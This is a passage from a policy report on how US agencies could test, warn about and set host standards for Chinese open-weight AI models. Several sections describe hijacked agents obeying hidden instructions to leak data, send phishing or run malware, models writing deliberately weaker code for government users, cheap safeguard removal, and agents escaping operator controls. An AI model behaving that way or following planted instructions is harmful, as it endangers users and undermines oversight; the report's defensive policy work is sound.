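| $28 million | Administration's request for 2027 | A larger CAISI, with no fixed share for Chinese models |
| $10–20 million | Remler, June 2026 | Evaluations of Chinese models only |
| $60 million | Remler, August 2026 | The whole centre, with regular evaluations of Chinese models |

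CAISI's current budget of $11 million is small for this kind of work. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the budget pays for about 36 people and leaves nothing for computing. CAISI can still produce a fast report occasionally, as it did with Kimi K3, but it would struggle to produce one every two weeks while also testing American models.

Remler's $10–20 million looks reasonable for the narrower task. Spread over 28 major releases, it comes to $360,000–$710,000 per model. That should cover a small team's time and a good deal of computing, but probably not expert laboratory studies in biology.

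The administration's $28 million could also be enough, depending on how CAISI spends it. NIST says the increase is meant to speed up AI innovation, spread the use of American AI abroad and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. A centre with those priorities might spend most of the extra $17 million on helping American companies. Congress could prevent this by reserving part of the money for evaluating foreign models. The case for $60 million is harder to judge because Remler doesn't break the figure down.

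Even if the centre is funded, a future Secretary could close it or give it different work, because the executive branch created it, and has renamed it twice, without an Act of Congress. In 2024, committees approved two bills that would have given the AI Safety Institute, or a similar body at NIST, a basis in law: the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Neither became law.

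### What the law allows

NIST can already test foreign models under its organic statute, the law that sets out its basic functions. The House Science Committee (2026) summarises these functions as keeping the national standards of measurement and providing the means and methods for making measurements that meet them. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also directs NIST to support research on how to measure AI systems, help develop voluntary standards and produce a framework for managing AI risks.

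Testing a model is a form of measurement, and neither law limits NIST to American products, though neither mentions 72-hour reports or Chinese models. Remler also concludes that NIST has the authority it needs and lacks only a clear order and enough money.

CAISI doesn't need a developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because the developer has already given everyone permission to download and run it. Some licences have conditions, mostly on business use. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. That requirement wouldn't cover an agency that runs the model only to test it.

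The same laws give NIST no power to demand weights, training data or early access from any company, American or foreign, so a Chinese developer can refuse a request without breaking US law. It could also write a licence that forbids government testing, or stop publishing its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing did so, CAISI would lose the access that its fastest and most reliable tests depend on, and a larger budget would not restore it.

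## When should CISA warn organisations about a foreign AI model?

CISA should warn organisations when testers have found a specific problem in a specific version of a model and users can do something about it. As of late November 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI do not appear to have issued such a warning about a foreign model. They published a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies in September, but they wrote it for American developers who want to stop others from copying their models.

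### What CISA can issue

Most of what CISA publishes is advice. It can give orders only to civilian federal agencies.

| Tool | Who has to act | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert or advisory | Nobody | Homeland Security Act of 2002, as amended |
| Catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities | Civilian federal agencies | A binding directive from 2021 |
| Binding operational directive | Civilian federal agencies | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 |
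| Emergency directive | Civilian federal agencies | The same act, as amended in 2015 |

An alert is a short notice about a current threat. An advisory is longer and usually explains how an attack works, how to spot it and how to stop it. CISA often writes advisories with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. In October 2026, for example, they said that Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, had facilitated hacking campaigns. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports that they also urged organisations to patch the flaws attackers had already exploited.

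The Homeland Security Act lets CISA share information about cybersecurity risks, a category broad enough to include AI models. A directive could also cover a model that agencies run on their own systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used one in 2017 to make agencies remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is poorly suited to warning about AI models. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number (a public identifier for a software vulnerability), attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy. A flaw in DeepSeek's phone app could meet these conditions, but a model's general tendency to obey planted instructions probably couldn't, because there is no faulty line of code to fix.

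In 2025 Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email could make its Copilot assistant leak company data. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer because it ran the product around the model, but nobody can fix every copy of a model that thousands of companies have downloaded.

### What the US and its allies have issued so far

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

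The agencies advise American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers and share intelligence. WaterISAC, which passes threat information to water utilities, told its members in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that these measures are for AI developers. A utility that already runs Qwen would learn nothing from the agencies' advisory about using the model safely.

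The closest thing to a warning for users is a July 2026 DHS order to remove DeepSeek products from civilian agencies. DHS also encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic and flag unusual activity until they had removed the products. Private companies could have used the same advice, but DHS made the order public only on 19 October, almost three months after the secretary signed it, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

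Some US allies have already warned people about DeepSeek. In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal data, including users' typing patterns. That July, the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning about DeepSeek's products but exempted open models that people run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. This exemption is a good precedent for CISA because it ties the warning to how people use the product.

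### Flaws in an app or a server

DeepSeek's app and servers have had security problems of the kind CISA already warns about. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the problem.

The following month NowSecure, which tests the security of phone apps, reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without encryption. The app encrypted other data with an outdated cipher whose key was written into the app, where an attacker could find it.

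An advisory could name the affected versions of the app and recommend deleting it until DeepSeek fixed these flaws. But DeepSeek has released newer versions since, so CISA would have to repeat the tests before issuing a warning.

DeepSeek's service stores user data in China by design, so no patch will remove the risk. Users can avoid it by running the weights themselves or using an American host.

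The evidence is weaker for the link to China Mobile that Feroot found on DeepSeek's login page. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* quotes a researcher who saw no data being sent in his own tests but thought the link was probably active for some users. An advisory should state that uncertainty.

None of these findings shows that the model's weights are unsafe. DHS's order blurred the distinction between the app and the model. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS said the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and cited research on the iPhone app. A company that had downloaded the weights would learn little about its own risk from that research.

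### Weaknesses in the model itself

Susceptibility to hijacking is harder to cover in an advisory, because the danger depends on what the user connects to the model. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can send replies is exposed to attack, but the same model could be harmless in a program that only summarises a company's own manuals.

CISA should still warn people about a severe case such as DeepSeek R1-0528, which NIST found far easier to hijack than American models, because a company can't see this weakness by looking at the model's ordinary answers. A warning would be justified if:

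- the weakness appears in a realistic setup, and a second team can reproduce it
- the model does clearly worse than others that people could use for the same job
- users can reduce the risk without waiting for the developer.

Insecure code is a harder case. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found that four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt said the user worked for the US government. The four were Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

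If the Booz Allen result is right, it matters a great deal to federal contractors. But CrowdStrike's similar experiment with DeepSeek-R1 showed how much such a result can depend on the prompts and on the judge that grades the code. CAISI should repeat the test, with American models included, before CISA issues an alert. In the meantime, contractors can protect themselves by checking all AI-written code for security flaws, which they should do anyway.

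### Models that help attackers

Advising organisations not to use a model that is good at hacking does not protect them from attackers who use it. Someone can use GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital whose staff have never heard of the model.

In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. It cites press reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

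After attacks like these, CISA can write its warning in the format it normally uses for hacking groups. Banks need to know how the attacker got in and what traces the tool leaves on a network. The model's name is less useful, because an attacker can often replace DeepSeek with another model and keep the rest of the tool.

CISA's best course is less clear when a model does well in a test but nobody has yet seen it used in an attack. The NSA published general advice in September 2026 on basic security measures that work against AI-assisted attackers, so another notice that repeated this advice with a new model's name would add little.

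A test result justifies an alert if it changes what defenders should do first. For example, a downloadable model that does well on ExploitBench, where the task is to turn a security patch into an attack, would leave users less time to install updates. CISA could then recommend patching browsers within two days instead of two weeks, and make this compulsory for civilian agencies. CISA already ordered those agencies in June 2026 to prioritise patches by risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

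The best time for CISA to warn organisations is before the developer releases the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's promised release date for the weights, which was enough time to warn hospitals and small utilities. Ding and Anderson report that before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, it told some organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, which gave them a chance to prepare.

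An alert of this kind shouldn't discourage defenders from using the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's attempts to investigate. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

### What an advisory on one model could contain

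Remler wants CISA's alerts to cover susceptibility to hijacking, connections to Chinese state-controlled infrastructure and inadequate security documentation. The alerts would also include guidance on detection, mitigation and safer alternatives.

Hijacking is the strongest of these grounds for a warning. The connections he has in mind concern DeepSeek's website, so they belong in a separate notice. Poor documentation is a good reason for a buyer to ask questions, but it doesn't warrant an alert because a security team would have nothing to fix.

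Here is how CISA could have written an advisory on R1-0528 in autumn 2025, using NIST's results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | DeepSeek R1-0528, including copies inside other products. NIST rated R1 and V3.1 less secure. |
| Conditions | The model reads emails, web pages or files from outsiders, and can also send messages, run code or use passwords. |
| Evidence | In simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. |
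| Detection | Search software inventories for the model. Check logs for unexpected messages, downloads or logins soon after the agent read outside material. |
| Mitigation | Have a person approve outgoing messages and new programs. Remove any passwords that the agent doesn't need. |
| Alternatives | Hijacking rates for other models on the same test. |
| Next review | When DeepSeek releases a new version, or after six months. |

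The row on alternatives could cause political trouble. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, so on this test a Chinese model might be among the safer choices. CISA would probably not want to recommend a product from a company under US trade restrictions. It could instead publish the attack success rates for all the models and let readers choose.

CISA would also have to handle updates differently than it does for ordinary software. Unlike a phone app, a downloaded copy of R1-0528 can't update itself, so it will have the same weakness in ten years. If DeepSeek's next model passes the test, CISA should say that the new version is unaffected and keep the warning for the old one. It should withdraw the warning only if later tests show that the original finding was wrong.

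### Objections to these warnings

One objection is that CISA would end up warning people about China instead of about flaws in the models. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China's Ministry of State Security has issued such a warning about American models, telling Chinese users that they risked espionage and backdoors if they used them through third-party services.

The developer's country is relevant when users send their data there. For downloaded weights, it gives CISA a reason to test a model but doesn't show that the model has a flaw. CISA would lose credibility with security teams if it treated a reason to test as evidence of a flaw.

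A related complaint is that American models can have the same weaknesses, and CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of DHS's privacy concerns about DeepSeek could apply to them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI* reports that in May 2025 DHS had also stopped its own staff from using ChatGPT and Claude and moved them to an in-house tool.

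This is a good reason to use one threshold for every model. If CISA would warn people about a Chinese agent that follows planted instructions half the time, it should also warn them about an American agent that does the same. CISA could still add a warning about where the Chinese service stores data.

CISA could also send so many alerts that people stop reading them. Remler's seven developers might make 28 major Chinese releases in a year, and if CISA issued an alert for each, most of the alerts would contain no urgent instruction. The exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue is useful because it is selective. In 2025 CISA added about 250 flaws to it, while researchers and companies published more than 40,000. CAISI can report on every major model, and CISA can save its alerts for findings that require someone to act.

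### The proposed sharing centre

CISA would need information about real attacks as well as test results. The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) proposed in the AI Action Plan would collect this information. Banks, power companies and water utilities already have similar centres, through which members warn each other about attacks.

In Remler's version, AI developers would share new attack methods and indicators of compromise (traces such as a malicious web address or file) without having to reveal trade secrets. CISA would combine these reports with capability tests to work out which models attackers find useful, then include the results in its public advisories. He estimates the initial cost at $10–15 million, which would come from CISA's cybersecurity budget, new money from Congress and membership fees.

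American developers can't supply all of this information, because they see misuse only on their own servers. The best evidence about Chinese open-weight models will come from victims and the security companies that investigate break-ins. The centre should therefore include banks, hospitals and firms such as CrowdStrike from the start.

Remler says competitive concerns have prevented meaningful information sharing between AI developers. They made some progress in 2025, when members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. But antitrust law is still a reasonable worry, because rivals could use their meetings to discuss prices or agree to shut out a competitor. Remler wants the Justice Department to issue guidance confirming that companies can share information in good faith without breaking the law.

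American developers would also have a commercial interest in warnings about cheaper Chinese models. CISA should therefore check their claims independently before publishing them.

The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by late November 2026. The government has launched a different body, Gold Eagle, under the June executive order. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes how AI companies, security firms and infrastructure operators use it to coordinate repairs to software flaws. Gold Eagle also helps CISA sort through reports of bugs found with AI and remove duplicates.

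Gold Eagle could tell a bank that a widely used program has a security flaw, while an AI-ISAC could tell the bank that someone is using a DeepSeek-powered tool to attack other banks. Many of the same companies would belong to both. Giving Gold Eagle a channel for attack reports would probably be quicker than setting up a new organisation, though some companies might share information more freely with a private body than with the government.

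### Legal protection and staff

Companies are more willing to share information if nobody can sue them for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them this protection when they share "cyber threat indicators" according to its rules. It also lets companies exchange these indicators without breaking antitrust law.

The act wasn't written with AI models in mind. A web address that malware contacts clearly counts as an indicator, and a hidden instruction that hijacks an agent probably does too, but a developer's opinion that a rival's model is getting better at hacking probably doesn't. The Justice Department's guidance would be most useful for that last kind of information.

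The protection has also become unreliable. The act lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it with short extensions, including one in early 2026 that ran until 30 September. After that date, companies are protected only if Congress renews the act again, so their lawyers are unlikely to approve a long-term commitment to an AI-ISAC. Renewing the act for several years might therefore help the centre more than the first $10 million.

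CISA has fewer people to do the work after its workforce fell from about 3,300 to about 2,400 in 2025. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was also absent from public discussion of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Congress has shown some interest in rebuilding CISA. On 12 November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed more money for the agency and protections for its staffing levels, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would let CISA bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies through a pilot programme.

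CAISI can test the models and send CISA the results, so CISA doesn't need its own model-testing team for the advisories described here. A few people at CISA who understand AI agents could turn the serious findings into instructions. Investigating attacks that use downloaded models would take more staff, because the evidence is scattered across the victims' networks.

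## Could common testing standards reach the companies that host foreign models?

Common testing standards could reach the American companies that sell access to Chinese models, because those companies operate under US law and want US customers. The standards would mostly not reach companies that download a model and run it themselves. As of late November 2026, NIST does not appear to have drafted standards for hosts, and the largest hosts say little publicly about what they test.

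### Why start with the hosts?

American cloud providers have more reason than Chinese developers to follow NIST's guidance. The guidance is voluntary for both, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell services to federal agencies and to large companies whose auditors ask about security.

Hosts are also where most businesses will get the biggest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Just holding the weights takes at least 12 Nvidia H200 chips. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* cites analysts who expect few customers to run K3 on their own machines because of the cost. If a few large hosts followed a standard, it could therefore cover much of K3's business use.

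A common testing standard for hosting companies would cover much less of the use of smaller models, which a company can run on a few chips. A company can also rent chips from a cloud provider and load a Chinese model itself, and the provider may not know which model is running.

### Who hosts and builds on Chinese models?

Microsoft announced in early 2025 that it would host DeepSeek-R1. By the summer of 2026, such announcements had become routine. Nvidia added GLM-5.2 to its trial service on 2 July, 16 days after the model's release. On 30 July, three days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's customers could use the model through another American company, Fireworks AI. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its platform for AI models, in September, according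 to etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026).

Other American companies build Chinese models into their own products:

| Company | Use of Chinese models | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls | November 2026 |
| DoorDash | Has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | November 2026 |
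| Anysphere | Built its own model for the Cursor coding tool on Kimi K2.5 | November 2026 |
| Coinbase | Halved its AI costs after moving to Kimi and GLM, according to its chief executive | October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model | July 2026 |

The Airbnb and DoorDash figures come from a House investigation, which IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) describes Anysphere's model. Inc. Russia covers Coinbase, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) covers Thinking Machines.

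Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators they had never paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

### What do hosts say they test?

Remler wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that only one major cloud provider had ever publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. Microsoft made that claim when it announced DeepSeek-R1. He says Microsoft's documentation now warns that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the risks. Those models include open-weight Chinese models.

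Remler wrote that Amazon and Google had never publicly claimed to have tested any Chinese model. That was a month before Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, so his account doesn't cover that launch. Either company may also test models privately, but customers can't compare unpublished results.

Nvidia (2026) is similarly cautious about GLM-5.2. Its model page says that Nvidia does not own the model and did not develop it, and that developers need to do additional testing for their own use. The page gives scores for mathematics, science, coding and the use of software tools, but none for jailbreaks or hijacking, and lists the training data as "undisclosed".

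Hosts have good reason to leave some testing to customers, because only the customer knows which files and passwords an agent can reach. But if the host does no testing, hundreds of customers have to repeat the same basic checks, and many small companies will skip them. DoorDash has the staff to run its own checks. According to Uren, it told investigators that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files.

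### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the name "Kimi K2" in their product. The K3 licence requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement if their total revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million a year. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

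In August 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating such agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3. The parties had not settled what data Moonshot would get or how it would check how many tokens customers used. Chinese media reported that Amazon's launch in September included a revenue-sharing deal, but did not give its terms on data.

These terms affect security. Moonshot needs a token count to calculate its share, but it doesn't need to see what customers wrote. If an agreement gave it access to prompts or detailed usage logs, customers could lose much of the privacy they expected from an American host. A testing standard should therefore require hosts to disclose what data they send to the developer, even if they keep the price secret.

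The licence also gives American hosts some bargaining power, because Moonshot now earns money when they sell K3. Amazon could refuse to offer the next Kimi model unless Moonshot gave an independent tester the weights two weeks before release. CAISI has no such leverage over Chinese developers. But Beijing might object. According to Inc. Russia, China has required registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, since 16 October 2026.

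### The proposed guidelines

Remler wants NIST to write security testing guidelines for US-based companies that host, distribute or provide managed access to models from "foreign adversary entities". The Commerce Department would develop them with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and with industry. They would cover at least:

- how easily jailbreaks get past the model's refusals
- how easily hidden instructions hijack it
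- political bias
- backdoors
- weak safeguards against misuse.

Hosts would publish the results and describe their security practices before offering the model. Remler expects this to make them compete on security, because a bank choosing between two clouds could see which one had tested K3 more thoroughly. NIST would also use CAISI's assessments to write advice on reducing the risks.

Publishing test results before hosting a model is the most useful part of the proposal, since customers would have the results before they built on the model. It would also slow hosts down. Microsoft's customers could use K3 within three days of its weights being released, which leaves time for quick tests of jailbreaks and hijacking but not for long ones. The guidelines could let a host offer the model after the quick tests if it says which tests remain.

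The word "distribute" needs more care because it would cover Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a free library that accepts uploads from anyone, so it can't test every model the way a paid service that offers 50 models can. It would be more realistic to ask Hugging Face to show any published test results next to the download button.

### What a standard needs besides a list of tests

A list of tests doesn't specify what counts as a pass, which copy of the model a host should test or when to test again. In a hypothetical example with made-up names, a Chinese company releases an open-weight model called Heron-1, and an American host called Prairie Cloud wants to sell access to it.

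Suppose the standard requires hijacking attacks to succeed less than 5% of the time. Prairie Cloud runs 300 attacks on Heron-1 and 12 succeed, which is 4%. With only 300 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, so Heron-1 fails if the standard requires 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. It would pass with the same 4% success rate in 3,000 attacks. The standard therefore has to specify the number of attempts or the required confidence, and someone other than the host should choose the attacks.

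Prairie Cloud then compresses Heron-1 to save money. The standard should identify each version by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The compressed copy has a new hash, so Prairie Cloud has to repeat the test, and this time 27 of the 300 attacks succeed. Prairie Cloud adds a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming documents, and the number falls to 6, or 2%. The plausible upper limit is just over 4%, so the service passes even under the stricter rule.

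The result applies only to the compressed Heron-1 behind that filter, so neither another host nor a customer that downloads the weights can reuse it. A customer that trains Heron-1 further on its own data should repeat the test, perhaps with tools that Prairie Cloud supplies.

Models would need regular retesting. ANI's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a major upgrade to Kimi K3 released about three months after the original.

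The standard also has to specify which company is responsible for testing. Microsoft's customers reached K3 through Fireworks AI, so Microsoft and Fireworks could each reasonably assume that the other had tested the model. Under the simplest rule, the company that runs the model would test it, and the company that sells access would check that the results exist.

Computing costs shouldn't be a serious obstacle. CAISI's test of cyber safeguards uses 930 prompts. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the answers would total 1.86 million tokens and cost about $28 at the $15 per million that Moonshot charges for K3's output. Automated searches for new attacks cost more, and the specialists who run the tests and check the results cost much more than the tokens.

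Ten hosts would waste money if each paid specialists to test identical weights. CAISI could test the original weights once and publish the results, and each host could then pay to test its own version and filters. Asking the developer to pay would save public money, but it would give the tester a reason to please the developer.

Numerical thresholds work best for hijacking and misuse. A pass mark for political bias would be hard to justify, because the same score could matter a great deal in a tool that summarises the news and hardly at all in one that tracks food deliveries. Hosts should publish the score and let customers decide whether it matters for their use. They should also report which checks they ran for backdoors, since no available test can rule them out.

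Remler overstates the case when he writes in Just Security that a model that passed such standards "would be considered safe", and that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The second claim can't be checked because nobody has set the thresholds yet. GLM-5.2 might well pass the hijacking part, since it resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

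Remler's model for turning guidance into an obligation is SP 800-171, a NIST publication on protecting controlled unclassified information. This is sensitive government information that isn't secret enough to classify, such as a technical drawing of an aircraft part. The guidance became compulsory for defence contractors in stages:

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Guidance | NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015. It had no power to make companies follow it. |
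| Contract clause | The Defense Department required contractors that handle this information to meet the requirements by the end of 2017. |
| Audit | In November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification programme. Some contractors can assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor. |

For years, contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance, and audits began a decade after the guidance. At that pace, audits under a testing standard issued in 2027 would begin in 2037.

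Another weakness of the comparison is that SP 800-171 lists fairly stable measures that an assessor can check for, such as requiring more than a password to log in. A hijacking test goes out of date when attackers find a better method, so a contract clause should require hosts to follow the current version of the tests and leave NIST to update the attacks and thresholds.

Remler expects cloud providers and big customers to adopt the standard first and federal buyers to follow. This could work for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have a lot of government business to lose. A small host with no federal customers would feel pressure only if its private customers asked for the test results.

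The House investigators' own proposals could also weaken this route. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to keep Chinese models out of government systems and federal contract work. If the government adopts that ban, a testing clause in those contracts would have no Chinese models to cover. The clause could still help if agencies required hosts to test every model they sell, including those sold only to private customers.

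### What has NIST drafted so far?

A standard for hosts could draw on two NIST drafts. In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute released a second draft of its guidelines, mainly for developers, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. A year later CAISI released a draft on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results. Neither draft sets a pass mark for hosting a foreign model.

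In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on data it keeps private, according to ExecutiveGov. A similar testbed could test models against hijacking attacks that their developers had never seen.

CAISI's newest guidance, published with the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks out of its operator's controls without anyone telling it to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the practices are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it leaves out hijacking. Hosts could still use some of the advice, such as limiting an agent's access to what it needs and having independent experts check the controls.

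The idea of testing hosts predates the concern about Chinese models. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecoms agency, recommended that testing of powerful open-weight models cover platforms and hosts as well as developers. CAISI could write a short first draft of a standard that applies its own hijacking and jailbreak tests to hosts, without waiting for agreement on how to test for backdoors.

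### Is a model safe if it runs on American servers?

Many companies argue that hosting a Chinese model in the United States removes the main danger. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Even the House committees accept that US hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

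Remler replies that political slant and vulnerability to hijacking are in the model's weights, so a copy hosted in Virginia has the same flaws as one hosted in Hangzhou. He also doubts that companies can keep Chinese models away from sensitive work, because code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

Both sides are right about different risks. An American server protects against a developer who reads the data or secretly changes the model, provided the hosting agreement doesn't let data go back to the developer. It doesn't protect against a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email. That weakness mainly helps ordinary criminals, who don't need any connection to the Chinese state to exploit it.

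Uren points out that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect, and that companies should plan for this wherever the model comes from. Published test results would help companies decide how much protection a particular model needs.

Hosts can also make a model safer than the weights alone by filtering requests, watching for suspicious customers and closing accounts. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without filters, so its results don't show how well a careful host could prevent misuse. A host's own tests would show how well it prevents misuse by its customers. But they wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the model and removing its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to Z.ai's latest open-weight model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing.

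### Chinese models only, or every model?

Remler's June proposal covered only models from foreign adversaries. In August he described a standard that any model, "American or foreign", could pass or fail.

The narrower rule, for Chinese models only, would create less work and focus on developers that rarely publish safety results and must help Chinese intelligence if asked. But it would be hard to apply. Anysphere, an American company, built its coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, while Thinking Machines used Kimi only to produce some early training data. Regulators would have to specify whether the rule covers either product, and companies would have a reason to hide a model's origins.

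Under a common rule, a host would test Anysphere's model because it is a coding model that people use as an agent, without first having to decide whether it counts as foreign. Allies would also find the results easier to accept. But American developers of open-weight models, who already struggle to match Chinese prices, would face the same tests. Exempting small models and little-used services would reduce that burden.

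A burdensome standard could also backfire. War on the Rocks warns that compliance rules may push developers towards less regulated services, possibly including ones in China that do no screening. A company that left Amazon for Moonshot's own API to avoid a delay would be worse off, because its data would go to Moonshot.

The Trump administration has considered a different approach, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites when they use Chinese models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without restricting it. Remler thinks such labels would be meaningless without public evaluations. The labels would at least help officials find out where the models are running, but a traveller who learned that Airbnb uses Qwen would still not know whether that version was easy to hijack.

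Supporters of open models worry that any special treatment will lead to a ban. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia also profits when companies run their own models, because they need chips to do it. An industry letter on open-weight models appeared on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, and Remler complains that it doesn't mention China. The omission may be deliberate, since people who think a model's origin shouldn't matter have no reason to single out China.

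Companies have strong practical reasons to use open models. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* puts the savings at 60% to 90%. The article also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which says that companies without a tested open-weight model in reserve are at a disadvantage in an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Testing would still be useful. Huang wants companies to use these models, and published results would help those companies. The conflict is over what happens when a model fails. If the host only has to publish the failure, customers could still choose the model for jobs where its weakness does little harm.

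## What has to be learned through classified testing and intelligence?

Public tests can't show whether a Chinese model could explain how to build a nuclear weapon, break into a real government network or be useful to an army. Government specialists can test released Chinese models for these abilities in secret, but only intelligence agencies can find out about unreleased ones. As of late November 2026, the government does not appear to have announced a classified testing programme for Chinese models.

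### What public tests can't answer

CAISI's published evaluations use unclassified tests, which leaves several questions open:

| Question | Why public tests fall short | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help design a nuclear weapon? | The correct answers are secret | Energy Department laboratories |
| Would its advice on biological or chemical weapons work? | A full test would double as a manual | The same laboratories, with health agencies |
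| Could it break into a government network? | Testers need an accurate copy of the network | NSA and CISA |
| How much would it help an army? | Testers need real plans and sensor data | Defense Department |
| What will the next model be able to do? | Only the developer has it | Intelligence agencies |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case because the law itself restricts the information. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, almost everything about designing and making nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The government has long claimed that this includes the work of private citizens, but the courts have never settled whether it does.

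An evaluator without the right clearance can't see the correct answers, so they can't tell a working design from a wrong one stated confidently. If GLM-5.2 did produce a working design, its answer might be classified, and the computer holding it would need protection.

No law automatically makes biological or chemical information secret, so CAISI can run unclassified tests in both subjects. But a thorough test would need a list of where beginners usually fail and which fixes work, and that list would itself help a beginner.

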